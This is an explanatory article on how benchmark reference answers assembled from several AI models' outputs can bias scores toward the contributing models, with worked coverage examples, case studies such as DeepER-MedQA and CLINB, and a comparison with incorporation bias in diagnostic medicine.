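# Benchmark reference answers merged from several AI models' outputs, and the bias they carry

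## What a reference answer is and why experts build it from AI outputs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI research assistants, now require answers several paragraphs long. To score such an answer, a grader usually needs a reference answer to compare it with. A benchmark's reference answers together form its gold standard.

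Experts can write reference answers from scratch, but some benchmark builders instead collect answers from several AI models and combine the good parts into one text, with or without an expert's editing. The result is a merged reference. A model whose output went into it is a contributor, and a model that is tested against it without having supplied any of it is an outside model. The obvious worry is about testing contributors, because each is compared with a text that is partly its own.

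Few researchers have measured the bias in references that experts merged by hand. Much of the evidence comes from similar methods, mainly software that pools points from many systems' answers, and a number measured in one setting may not hold in another.

### From question to score

*DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 100 medical research questions, one of which is "What are the earliest imaging features of macular telangiectasia type 2?" The disease damages the macula, the part of the retina that serves central vision. The reference answer is one dense paragraph that lists signs including thinning of the retina on the side nearer the temple, scattered bright dots in the outer retinal layers, dark regions in the mosaic of cone cells, and dark cavities in the inner retina. In a typical benchmark, the model under test writes a response, and a grader, either a person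 or another model, scores it against the reference.

The grader could simply give one overall mark. Many builders prefer to break the reference into key points, each of them a separate claim or item that a good answer should contain. The share of the key points that a response contains is its coverage score. Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody divides the macular reference into six key points and that a response mentions three of them. Its coverage is 3/6, or 50%. Builders often add weights and partial credit:

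coverage = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of key point i, and sᵢ is the credit, between 0 and 1, for how well the response conveys it. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for AI systems that do scientific research, uses this kind of scheme for literature reviews. Essential points count twice as much as merely valuable ones, and a response can get no credit, half credit or full credit for each point. If two of the six macular points were essential, the weights would add up to eight, and a response that fully conveyed both essential points and one other would score 5/8, or about 63%. A correct statement that isn't on the list earns nothing, even if a doctor would find it useful.

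A list of key points with weights is a simple rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. A rubric can replace a full reference text, and it can include items that no reference text would, such as penalties for likely mistakes. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its criteria weights from −5 to 5, and the negative weights deduct marks for mistakes such as false statements or off-topic tangents. The format makes little difference to the problem of contributors, because a rubric built from five models' answers has those five models as contributors, just as a merged paragraph would.

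Reading long answers is slow, so builders increasingly use an LLM judge, a large language model that receives the question, the response and often the reference, and returns a score. How well the judge grades depends a good deal on the reference. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) found that a weak judge with good human-written references agreed with human annotators more closely than a stronger judge with machine-written ones.

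### Why long answers need a constructed reference

Multiple-choice questions need none of this, because the answer key is a letter that a few lines of code can check. *AstaBench* also includes a multiple-choice test of 85 biomedical questions, scored by the fraction a system gets right. But such tests leave out much of what people want from these systems. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, treats earlier benchmarks' reliance on exam-style tasks with short answers as a core limitation.

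A question that needs a long answer can have many good ones. For example, *AstaBench* includes the literature-review question "How is diversity typically evaluated in recommendation systems?" One good report might go through the metrics one by one, another might start from what users notice, and the two might share only half their content. The benchmark builder has no source to look up which points a good report must include, so somebody has to decide.

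Medicine also does not always have a single ground truth, as Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for judging the risk of bias in studies of medical question-answering systems. They ask researchers to decide in advance what the standard rests on, such as guidelines or expert consensus, and to justify the choice.

The builders' choices set the highest performance the benchmark can measure. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues that no system can score higher than the gold standard, because the gold standard is ideal performance by definition. The paper starts with search engines but extends the argument to any comparison of a system's output with a gold standard. A response that improves on the reference, say by adding an early sign of the disease that the reference omits, gets no credit for it and may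 even lose marks if the grader treats the difference as an error.

### Why builders start from model outputs

The most obvious reason experts build reference answers from AI outputs is to save time. Krumdick and colleagues report that each question in their business and finance benchmark took about an hour to create, and those questions have one definite answer. Open-ended tasks take far longer. Sharma and colleagues had people write and review every rubric item by hand, partly to avoid anchoring, in which seeing a suggested answer first sways a person's judgment. Their benchmark took more than 2,800 hours for 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours a task. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark that needed 262 physicians, and say the prohibitive cost of expert construction directly motivates automated methods. Using model outputs doesn't eliminate the expense.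 Wang and colleagues took their candidate answers from AI systems and still give the high cost of expert curation as their reason for stopping at 100 questions.

Models also save calendar time. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related but different practice, using LLMs to judge search results. It notes that human assessors need coordination and training, whereas a model produces labels almost at once, so researchers can cover more tasks and evaluate more often.

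Building a reference answer from AI outputs saves money and time, but the argument for its quality is that several outputs together can cover more than one expert would. One expert knows some parts of a question better than others and has habits about what to mention. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses reference answers drafted by specialists with at least five years' experience, and it concedes that a single expert reference cannot capture the full range of acceptable answers. *AstaBench* responds to a similar concern. An earlier version of its literature-review test took its key points from two annotators, and its creators worried that systems could game the test by catering to those two people's preferences. The newer version pools key points from the answers of ten AI systems.

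There is some evidence that pooling gives a better list. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked three rubrics for each question: one pooled by software from several systems' reports, one generated by a language model from its own knowledge, and an older one written by people. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their head-to-head comparisons, the model-generated rubrics won 40%, and the human-written rubrics won 28%.

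This counts in favour of pooling, but it comes from a small study of automatic merging, with 25 questions. The human rubrics came from the same earlier dataset whose narrowness had prompted the change. The experts judged how comprehensive and usable the lists were, and a list can do well on both and still bias a ranking towards the systems whose outputs went into it.

The coverage argument also doesn't require the sources to be AI models. Five specialists working independently would widen the list too, but models are a cheaper way to get several authors.

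Two medical studies from 2026 show the range of choices. In the first, a cardiology study titled *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, three specialists rated the articles that five search tools had retrieved, and the highly rated articles became the gold standard for judging those same tools. This closely resembles a merged reference answer, but with lists of articles instead of prose. The specialists decided which articles were relevant, but the pool they rated could not include an article that all five tools had missed.

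The dental study *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* (2026) instead used no AI at any stage of writing its reference answers. One investigator wrote them all within six days, from the research literature and clinical guidelines, before anyone put the questions to the seven AI systems under test. This kept the tested systems' outputs out of the references, but relying on one writer brings back the narrowness that pooling is meant to correct.

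### Writing questions, supplying the reference, grading

A model can help write a benchmark's questions, help write its reference answers, or act as an evaluator. It helps to consider these uses separately because a safeguard for one does little for the others. Ye and colleagues also treat them as separate sources of bias.

Models can write a benchmark's questions. In one *AstaBench* test, AI agents carry out small research projects that a program proposed by combining ideas from pairs of published papers. Human raters discarded infeasible projects and repaired others. A model that writes questions may choose topics or phrasings that suit systems like itself, which could bias the questions even if experts write every reference answer by hand.

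Models can be contributors to the reference, as when software pools key points from their answers or an expert picks the best of several drafts. Wang and colleagues have experts choose among answers from four AI systems, and another model merges several answers when no single answer is adequate.

Models can also grade answers. An LLM judge may be biased even when the reference is entirely human-written and so has no contributing models. Dietz and colleagues describe a tendency of LLM judges to give higher scores to text from their own model family, which other researchers call self-preference. If the judge is related to a model that contributed to the reference, that model's response may gain twice, once because the reference contains its points and once because the judge scores its style more highly. The final score does not show the two gains separately.

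Builders often respond to such worries with blinding, hiding from an expert or grader which model produced a text. Wang and colleagues hid the four systems' names from the experts who judged the answers. When blinding works, it guards against prejudice for or against a named system, but Ye and colleagues caution that stylistic markers in AI text can reveal the source. They recommend asking evaluators whether they could tell. Even with perfect blinding, the passage an expert picks still comes from one of the contributing models.

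### Circularity and plain error

The central problem with merged references is circularity. When a model has helped to make the reference, its score partly measures its agreement with itself. A ranking that includes such a model therefore reflects both how well each model answers and whether it contributed to the reference, which puts outside models at a disadvantage.

Dietz and colleagues give an extreme example from search. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks documents by the keywords they share with a query. If researchers declared BM25's ten highest-ranked documents to be the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score on its top ten results, and nobody would accept this as a test. A merged reference has the same problem to a lesser degree, because each contributing model supplies only part of the text and an expert may have removed the worst of it.

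A simple error in a reference answer has a different effect from circularity. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a widely used test of conversational ability, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. A judge that grades against this reference will mark down any model that answers 3, whichever company built it, and correcting the number fixes the problem. Correcting errors doesn't remove circularity, because even when every key point in a merged reference is true and relevant, the list may still favor points the contributing models tend to mention over equally justified points an outside model tends to mention.

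The two can overlap. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote those MT-Bench references, so a mistake in them could favour GPT-4 and any model that makes the same mistake. An error that a reference inherits from a contributor lowers most models' scores and may raise the contributor's. Checking facts removes this part of the problem, which is probably the easiest part to remove.

Wang and colleagues ranked the four systems using experts' direct scores of their answers, not comparisons with the reference answers. The experts didn't know which system had written each answer. This ranking avoids the circularity of a merged reference. But the benchmark names DeepER-Med, which the same researchers built, as the source of the reference answer to the macular question. Anyone who later uses the 100 references to rank the same four systems will, on that question, compare DeepER-Med with an answer it supplied.

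## How several AI outputs become one reference answer

Benchmark builders have no common procedure for merging AI outputs, and most skip some of the steps below. The steps roughly follow the order Wang and colleagues used to write reference answers for DeepER-MedQA, their set of 100 medical questions. The steps they left out come from other projects. Most of the steps involve a choice that can help one model more than another.

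### From raw outputs to a reviewed text

The builders first choose which models to ask. Wang and colleagues used three established research tools (OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google AI Mode) and their own system, DeepER-Med. This choice determines which models benefit as contributors. Closely related models may benefit too, since a new version of a model probably keeps some of the old one's habits. *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025), a Japanese project, deliberately took its three contributors from different model families, which at least spreads the benefit.

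How the models are prompted also affects the merged answer. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same instruction and did not let them search the web. Although the conditions were identical, the ban presumably put the model that searches best at the greatest disadvantage. They also kept only one answer per model for each question, so the points available to merge depended partly on chance.

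Next, the builders try to hide which system produced each answer. Wang and colleagues masked the systems' names and put every output into a common template, with a short answer, a detailed report and a list of references. They modelled the template on the format of their own system, DeepER-Med, so its answers needed the least rearranging and may have read more naturally than the others. The choice and style of citations may also reveal the vendor, so *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) treats its comparisons of answers with visible citations as secondary.

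Some builders then split the answers into separate claims and group the equivalent ones, and how they do this affects scores. Suppose one answer to the macular question mentions "thinning of the retina" and another "thinning on the side nearer the temple". If the builder treats these as one claim and keeps the more specific wording, a response that mentions only thinning may get half credit. If the builder lists them separately, a model that gives the detail earns two points for one observation. Finer splitting generally helps models that write long, detailed answers.

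Experts can accept a claim, correct it, reject it or add one that no model produced. Only additions can repair an omission that all the models share, and they are probably the hardest to make, because the expert has to notice that something is missing while reading several fluent answers. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) offers a method for the checking, although it aimed to assess AI answers, not to build a merged reference. Three doctors judged individual facts without knowing whether they came from a model or a medical review, because the researchers worried that doctors who knew would be too hard on the models.

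In DeepER-MedQA, 11 experts judged whole answers instead. Each expert reviewed answers to the questions they had contributed and picked one or more good ones as candidates for the reference. If a candidate cited a fabricated or untraceable paper, it was then replaced with another good answer. This keeps invented citations out of the gold standard, but it can also remove a correct and unusual point along with a bad citation. The rule also suits DeepER-Med, which retrieves its references directly from databases and does not rely on a language model to write them.

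The experts named DeepER-Med's answer as the best, alone or jointly, on 60 of the 100 questions, and the next system's on 43. If those choices carried through to the final references, DeepER-Med supplied more of them than any other contributor. Wang and colleagues do not say in their account of the procedure how many references came from each system, or how many combined several answers. The people who wrote the questions and judged the answers also co-wrote the paper that introduces DeepER-Med, so the fairness of their choices depends heavily on how well the masking worked.

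When judgments conflict, builders can take a vote, ask a more senior expert, or keep revising until everyone agrees. Wang and colleagues revised each reference until both the experts and GPT-5.2-pro, an OpenAI model, approved it. This effectively gave the model a veto, which could favour the kind of statement that OpenAI's own research tool would make. *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning across several fields, labels its multiple-choice questions by a vote among three model outputs. For its other tasks, it stores three separately generated references without merging them.

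The person or model that merges the answers can contribute to the reference answer without having answered the question. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2-pro merge the answers, and a human then reviewed the result.

*ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a financial research benchmark built with help from more than 50 experts from over 40 organisations. For each of 40 report-writing tasks, financial experts drafted a rubric, GPT-5.4 refined it, at least three more experts reviewed it, and the organisers settled the final version. Gemini-3.1-Pro then graded the reports, and the rubric score made up 80% of the total. Starting from an expert's draft probably limits the editing model's influence, but GPT-5.4's edits could still build its own standards for a good report into the rubric. GPT-5.4 also helped to turn bank staff's queries and published reports into the task prompts.

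The last step is review, often with some standardising of length and style. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, specialists wrote the references, and at least two other experts checked each one for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The researchers aimed for 150 to 400 words of neutral prose, without the bullet points and headings typical of models. A merged reference could be treated the same way. The style rules would remove some signs of which models contributed, and somebody would have to decide which models' points to cut to meet the word limit.

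### What different ways of combining keep and lose

Builders can pick the best output, combine all acceptable claims, keep only the claims that several models share, or use the outputs as notes for a fresh answer. A small calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a question has 20 valid points and 10 plausible mistakes, and each of three models includes any given valid point with probability p = 0.6 and any given mistake with probability q = 0.1. If the models behave independently, a valid point appears in at least one answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, and in at least two with probability 3p² − 2p³. The same formulas with q in place of p give the probabilities for a mistake.

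| Method | Valid points kept | Valid points missed | Mistakes, before any expert check | Approximate length in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's answer | 12.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 13 |
| Union of all three answers | 18.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 21 |
| Claims in at least two answers | 13.0 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 13 |

These numbers are invented, and the row for one answer assumes a typical answer, though an expert would hope to pick a better one. The union misses very little, but it is long and has the most mistakes for the expert to find. Requiring two models to agree removes most of the mistakes and misses about as much as a single answer.

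The weakest part is the assumption that the models make mistakes independently. Models learn from similar text and make some of the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues cite research on correlated errors as a reason not to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation. If all three models made exactly the same mistakes, requiring agreement would remove none of them.

### Picking one output

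A reference answer picked from one model's output keeps that model's omissions and any mistakes the expert doesn't correct. It also keeps the model's wording and structure, so it resembles that model's output more closely than a merged answer would.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method to build *RPC-Bench*, a test of how well models understand computer science papers. They started from exchanges between peer reviewers and authors on OpenReview, a public reviewing site. GPT-4o split the exchanges into comments and replies. GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek-V3 then each rewrote these pairs as questions and answers. Human annotators, who saw the models only as "Model1" and "Model2" in random order, chose the better version or wrote their own if neither was good enough.

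Four people with at least a master's degree did this work, two as annotators and two as reviewers. Reviewers who rejected an item had to explain why and send it back. This stage removed a further 8.87% of the items because they were poor or could not be answered from the paper alone.

In the validation and test sets, 65.53% of the final answers came from humans, 22.48% from DeepSeek and 11.99% from GLM. About two-thirds of the model answers that the annotators kept were therefore DeepSeek's. The questions, however, came mostly from the models. DeepSeek supplied 52.15% of them and GLM 29.20%, while humans supplied only 18.65%.

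Chen, Zhang and colleagues then ranked newer versions of both contributors. On a combined measure of correctness and completeness, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.9 and GLM-4.7 scored 53.0, well behind GPT-5 at 68.2. This doesn't rule out a small contributor advantage, because nobody knows what the two would have scored against references written entirely by humans. But there is good reason to expect less bias here than in DeepER-MedQA, because the papers' authors supplied the facts in the answers and the models were only supposed to reword them. A model rewording an answer can drop a point or phrase it in its usual style, but it has little room to choose what the answer covers.

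### Pooling claims

A union includes every claim that passes checking, whichever model made it, so a model that makes more acceptable claims gets more of them into the list. *AstaBench*'s pooled key points are a union of this general kind, merged by software. Unions grow quickly, so builders often have to shorten them.

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it matters which items are cut from a merged list. The benchmark has about 21,400 questions from 75 research fields, drawn from survey articles, which summarise the existing work on a topic. For each question, the model gpt-4.1-mini writes one rubric from an answer based on the survey and another from the question alone. The model then combines the two, removes duplicates, ranks the remaining items by importance and keeps the top eight. About 61% of the items in these hybrid rubrics come from the survey-based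 rubrics.

Of the rubric types that 31 PhD-level annotators checked, those written only from the model's memory had the highest rate of empty, mistaken or unclear items, at 11%. Some items cited papers that do not exist, so for the hybrid rubrics, Yifei and colleagues dropped any item whose cited paper their software could not match to an article on Google Scholar. Their method combines two sources of information, not several models' answers, since gpt-4.1-mini wrote both lists. But the same problem would arise with five contributors, because whoever ranks the claims for a list of only eight decides whose claims are included.

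Pooling also works with human answers alone. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling a mouse tumour virus causes breast cancer in humans. Three experts, from a group of seven, answered the specialist questions on each paper without seeing the models' outputs. The researchers then combined the three experts' long answers into one reference. The experts had mostly made compatible points about different aspects of the papers, which is close to ideal for pooling.

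Even this reference was incomplete. Across 75 long answers, the researchers found that each model made 51 to 62 points that the source papers supported but no expert had mentioned. Each model also left out 64 to 68 points that the experts had made. Adding model outputs to the reference might well have filled some of the gaps, but leaving them out had the advantage that none of the four models tested had contributed to the reference. However, one of those models, GPT-5, was also the grader.

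Keeping only shared claims gives a shorter and more cautious reference, but it loses correct information that only one model gave. The Japanese benchmark applies a related rule to whole responses. It started with a million responses per question from each of three models, filtered out likely hallucinations using rules and frequency, and kept 1,000 responses per question based on length and how representative they were. The benchmark was meant to describe the range of probable answers, so discarding rare ones was reasonable. In medicine, though, a doctor may most need a point that few responses include. Rewarding agreement also favours models that answer like the others, and two models from the same family could outvote a better-informed third.

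### Using outputs as notes

An expert or a model can also read all the outputs and write a new answer. This gives the writer the most control over length and can remove much of the contributors' wording. But it can lose good material, and the writer may add mistakes that none of the contributors made.

Wu and colleagues measured how much was lost when a fully automatic system merged several models' answers. They built the system to answer research questions, not to make benchmark references. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 questions. Grok 4.6 made structured notes on the answers' claims, agreements, conflicts and sources. In a separate step, it wrote a final answer from the notes without seeing the original answers. The final answers were then checked against an independent set of criteria. When exactly one of the three models had met a criterion, the final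 answer met it only 51.1% of the time. When the answers were merged directly in one step, the figure was 43.7%.

Even a careful rewrite lost almost half of the good points that only one model had made. On a 100-point scale, the final answers scored 0.47 points higher on average than Claude Opus 5's (95% interval −0.69 to 1.61), so it isn't clear that merging beat using the best contributor alone. The lead over direct merging is also uncertain, because it reversed on 68 tasks where the records of which models had run matched. A human editor might keep more of the points that only one model made, but these results are a reason to check.

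In *CLINB*, Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) used AI-assisted answers as source material for rubrics about climate change. Forty academic experts and 17 volunteers from a climate education group edited outlines and drafts from Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce at least three answers per question. The model also wrote one answer by itself and another that merged the existing ones. The experts and volunteers compared the answers in pairs, never judging their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted a rubric from all the answers and preferences, and six senior academics edited the final version. The main description of the comparisons does not mention hiding which answers came from the model alone. Experts merged several versions of AI material that all came from one model family, Gemini, whereas DeepER-MedQA drew on tools from several organisations.

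Huebscher and colleagues then ranked both Gemini models against models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth of seven, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was last. Any help the Gemini models got from the rubrics was not enough to put them ahead.

Another of their results suggests that the rubrics raised the ranking of the answers they came from. The ranking included the best human-edited answer to each question, and with the rubrics these answers placed above Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers removed the question-specific rubrics, both models overtook the edited answers, while the top half of the ranking stayed the same. Huebscher and colleagues infer that the rubrics mainly help to distinguish between the kinds of response used to develop them. The rubrics may also have helped the judge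 notice real strengths it would otherwise miss, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. But the judge's written reasons show that, with a rubric, it often gave high marks to statements that matched the rubric but had no supporting reference, which is one way a contributor to the rubric could gain.

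## Why a merged reference raises its contributors' scores

A merged reference gives its contributors an advantage mostly through arithmetic. An invented example shows this more clearly than a real benchmark can, because we know every correct point in the example.

Let A be the set of claims in a model's response and R the set of claims in the reference. Then:

coverage = |A ∩ R| / |R|

precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|

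Vertical bars give the number of claims in a set, and A ∩ R contains the claims that appear in both A and R. Coverage is the earlier formula with equal weights and no partial credit. Precision is the share of the response's claims that also appear in the reference. Using coverage alone would reward padding, so a benchmark builder may want both.

### A worked example

Suppose exactly ten points about a question are true and worth making. Model A's answer includes points 1 to 6, model B's includes 3 to 8, and model C's includes 5 to 10. Each answer covers 60% of the points and contains nothing false, so a fair test would score them equally. A benchmark builder merges the answers from A and B into a reference, which leaves C as an outside model.

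| Reference | Points in it | A's coverage | B's coverage | C's coverage | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged from A and B | 1–8 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Merged, then experts add points 9 and 10 | 1–10 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Merged, and experts accept a false claim made only by A | 1–8 and the false claim | 78% | 67% | 44% | 33 points |
| Merged, with A held out | 3–8 | 67% | 100% | 67% | 0 |

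With the merged reference, A leads C by 25 points, all of it contributor advantage. Precision is biased too, with A and B both at 100% and C at 67%, as if C had made up a third of its answer.

The merged reference is unfair because the two points it lacks are the two that both contributors missed. If it instead lacked two of the ten true points chosen at random, each model would still cover 60% of the remainder on average.

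Experts can fully correct this by adding points 9 and 10. If they think of only one, A's score is still 11 points higher.

In the third row, A makes a seventh claim, which is false, and the experts leave it in the reference. A now matches seven of the nine items and scores higher than B, which makes just as many true claims and no false ones.

In the last row, the builder has removed A's answer from the reference, leaving only B's points. A's score falls by 8 percentage points, from 75% to 67%, but its lead over C falls from 25 percentage points to zero. Most of that change comes from C's score, which rises by 17 percentage points because the reference no longer contains points 1 and 2, which C doesn't make. The drop in a contributor's own score can therefore understate the change in its lead, here by a factor of three.

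The gap can be wider still. Suppose the reference has r points, of which A matches a and C matches c, and that u of them came from A alone and are not in C's answer. Removing A's answer changes the two scores as follows:

fall in A's score = u(r − a) / r(r − u)

rise in C's score = uc / r(r − u)

As a approaches r, the fall in A's score shrinks towards zero. So when the builder holds out a model that supplied nearly the whole reference, that model's score can stay almost the same, even though it had the most influence.

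The method of merging also affects the scores. If the builder had kept only the claims that A and B share, the reference would contain points 3 to 6. A and B would both score 100% and C would score 50%, so this more cautious rule would double A's lead over C.

### Other ways a contributor gains

Adding contributors helps only to the extent that they miss different things. If B had made the same six points as A, the merged reference would contain only those six. A would score 100% and C 33%.

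Some evidence suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

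Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, regardless of who built them. This makes choosing contributors harder, because builders want the best models. The data cover wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, not omissions from long answers, but models that make the same mistakes probably also overlook some of the same things.

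Shared mistakes can also get into the reference. An expert who sees the same false claim in two drafts may take the repetition as confirmation. If A and B both make the false claim in the example, both score 78% and C scores 44%.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate their own test questions and answers in mathematics and language understanding, and found that models generally did better on the tests they had made. To isolate the effect of wrong answers in the key, the researchers kept questions written by people and replaced only the answers with a model's own. A model that makes a mistake in the key tends to repeat it in the test and get credit for it. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of topics accounted for 18% and 11%, and the wording of the questions for the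 rest.

Those proportions probably don't apply to merged references. Each key came from one model, and almost all that mattered was whether a single answer was right, so little could be left out. In a long answer that experts have checked for errors, omissions may well matter more than mistakes.

A merged reference can also raise a contributor's score through its wording. Some older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, score a text by the word sequences it shares with a reference, so a contributor scores higher when the reference contains its own phrases. An LLM judge or a person should be able to recognise a paraphrase, but may not always give it full credit. If a strict grader gives C only half credit for two of its four matching points, C's coverage in the example falls from 50% to 38%.

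Models seem to keep some of their writing habits even when told to vary their style. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write passages for a translation test, with varied topics, lengths and styles. In Bemba and Aymara, two languages for which models have relatively little training text, each model's passages resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' passages, even across topics. When each model both wrote the passages and graded the translations, it ranked itself first on average. The grading used no reference translations, so this result can't show how much a contributor gains from its own wording in a reference. But the result makes it plausible that an editor who keeps a model's sentences also keeps something that favors that model.

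How the builder splits points into items can affect the scores in the same way as an error. Suppose A spreads point 1 over two sentences and the builder lists them as two items. The reference then has nine items, and the scores are 78%, 67% and 44%, the same as with the false claim. Every item is true, so fact-checking won't find the problem.

A model can also benefit without having contributed. For example, A's developer might release a successor that makes points 1 to 5 and point 9. It would cover 60% of the truth, like the other models, and score 63% against the merged reference, even though none of its output went into that reference. C also covers 60% and did not contribute, but it scores 50%. A benchmark that names only its contributors would not reveal this advantage.

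### The ceiling

Now suppose a much better model, D, makes all ten points. Its coverage of the merged reference is 100%, but its precision is only 80%, because points 9 and 10 aren't in the reference and count as mistakes. A model that made only the eight points in the reference would get 100% on both measures and beat D.

Ian Soboroff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes this limit in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. The proof concerns search engines, where the answer key is a list of relevant documents for each query. An ideal ranking puts every listed document ahead of every unlisted one, and the usual measures give it the maximum score. Placing an unlisted document near the top can't raise the score above that maximum and may lower it, even if the document is relevant.

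Soboroff concludes that when a language model writes the answer key, a better model released later may score below the old one because it finds things the old one missed or got wrong.

Kim and colleagues observed a similar effect. They took the most accurate model from each company, used its multiple-choice answers as the key, and compared every other model's score on that key with its true accuracy. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially those from the same company. Stronger models scored too low because they lost a mark whenever they were right and the key was wrong. Each key came from a single model, which is the case where the ceiling on scores is lowest.

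A merged reference can measure some improvement over the models that contributed to it. The reference from A and B contains eight true points, although neither model made more than six. Soboroff accepts a version of this argument. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which has compared search systems every year since 1991, organisers pool the top results from many systems, and the person who wrote each query judges which are relevant. The pool contains more information than any single system, so it can measure each of them. Soboroff warns that a later system could still improve beyond what the pool can measure, but adds that this hasn't yet shown up in well-judged collections pooled from older systems. This is a reason not to treat every merged reference as obsolete once a new model appears.

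A key can also be better than the systems it measures because whoever made it knew more. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which raised the worry about circularity early, offers this as a possible answer. Another possible answer is that the labelling model may be too expensive to use as a search system. Neither helps a merged reference much if the models being ranked are also its contributors. The extra knowledge then has to come from the experts, and it helps only where they add to the drafts or correct them.

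Pooling has a further weakness when agreement decides what counts as correct. In a 2001 experiment, Soboroff and two colleagues labelled random documents from TREC's pools as relevant, and the best systems appeared to be among the worst. Other researchers later explained why. In one year's data, about 11 systems on average had found each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one. The random labels tended to favour documents that many systems had found, but the best systems succeed partly by finding documents that others miss.

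The worked example shows a similar effect. Suppose A, B and C all contribute and the builder keeps the points that at least two of them make. The reference then contains points 3 to 8. A and C score 67%, while B scores 100% because it is more typical than the others, though no better.

### Incorporation bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available account of which patients have the disease. Incorporation bias occurs when the test's own results help determine that standard, which usually makes the test look more accurate than it is.

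*Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) gives the example of a study of children with shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study measured how well X-rays and CT scans detect a faulty shunt, and counted a shunt as faulty if the neurosurgeon decided to operate on it. But the surgeons had almost certainly looked at the images before deciding.

Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016), in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, simulated how much difference this can make for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease that only an autopsy can confirm with certainty. Doctors diagnose living patients with a composite standard that requires rapidly progressing dementia, at least two of four clinical symptoms, and a positive result on at least one of three tests. One of those tests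 checks the spinal fluid for a protein called 14-3-3. The study compared the protein test's apparent accuracy with its true accuracy in 378 simulated scenarios, each with 5,000 patients.

The composite standard generally exaggerated the test's specificity, its ability to clear people without the disease, by up to 20 percentage points. It also exaggerated sensitivity, the ability to detect people with the disease, in more than three-quarters of the scenarios. In the scenario the researchers considered most realistic, both were about 5 points too high. About 400 of the simulated patients did not have the disease but were positive on both the protein test and the composite. The study design counted each of these test errors as a success, just as a benchmark counts model A's false claim as correct when an expert has accepted it into the reference.

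The bias sometimes lowered the protein test's score instead. When the test was very good at clearing healthy people, it correctly cleared some patients whom the composite had wrongly labelled as ill, and the design counted these as misses. A merged reference can lower a contributor's score in the same way. If the experts accept three false claims made only by B, the reference has 11 items and A scores 55%, below its true 60%. The outside model, C, scores 36%, so A still leads it.

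Worster and Carpenter also point out that incorporation bias matters little when a test looks poor in spite of it, because its true performance can only be worse. In a benchmark, the bias is therefore most worrying when a contributor comes first, and it matters little for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came last in Huebscher and colleagues' climate benchmark despite having contributed to its rubrics.

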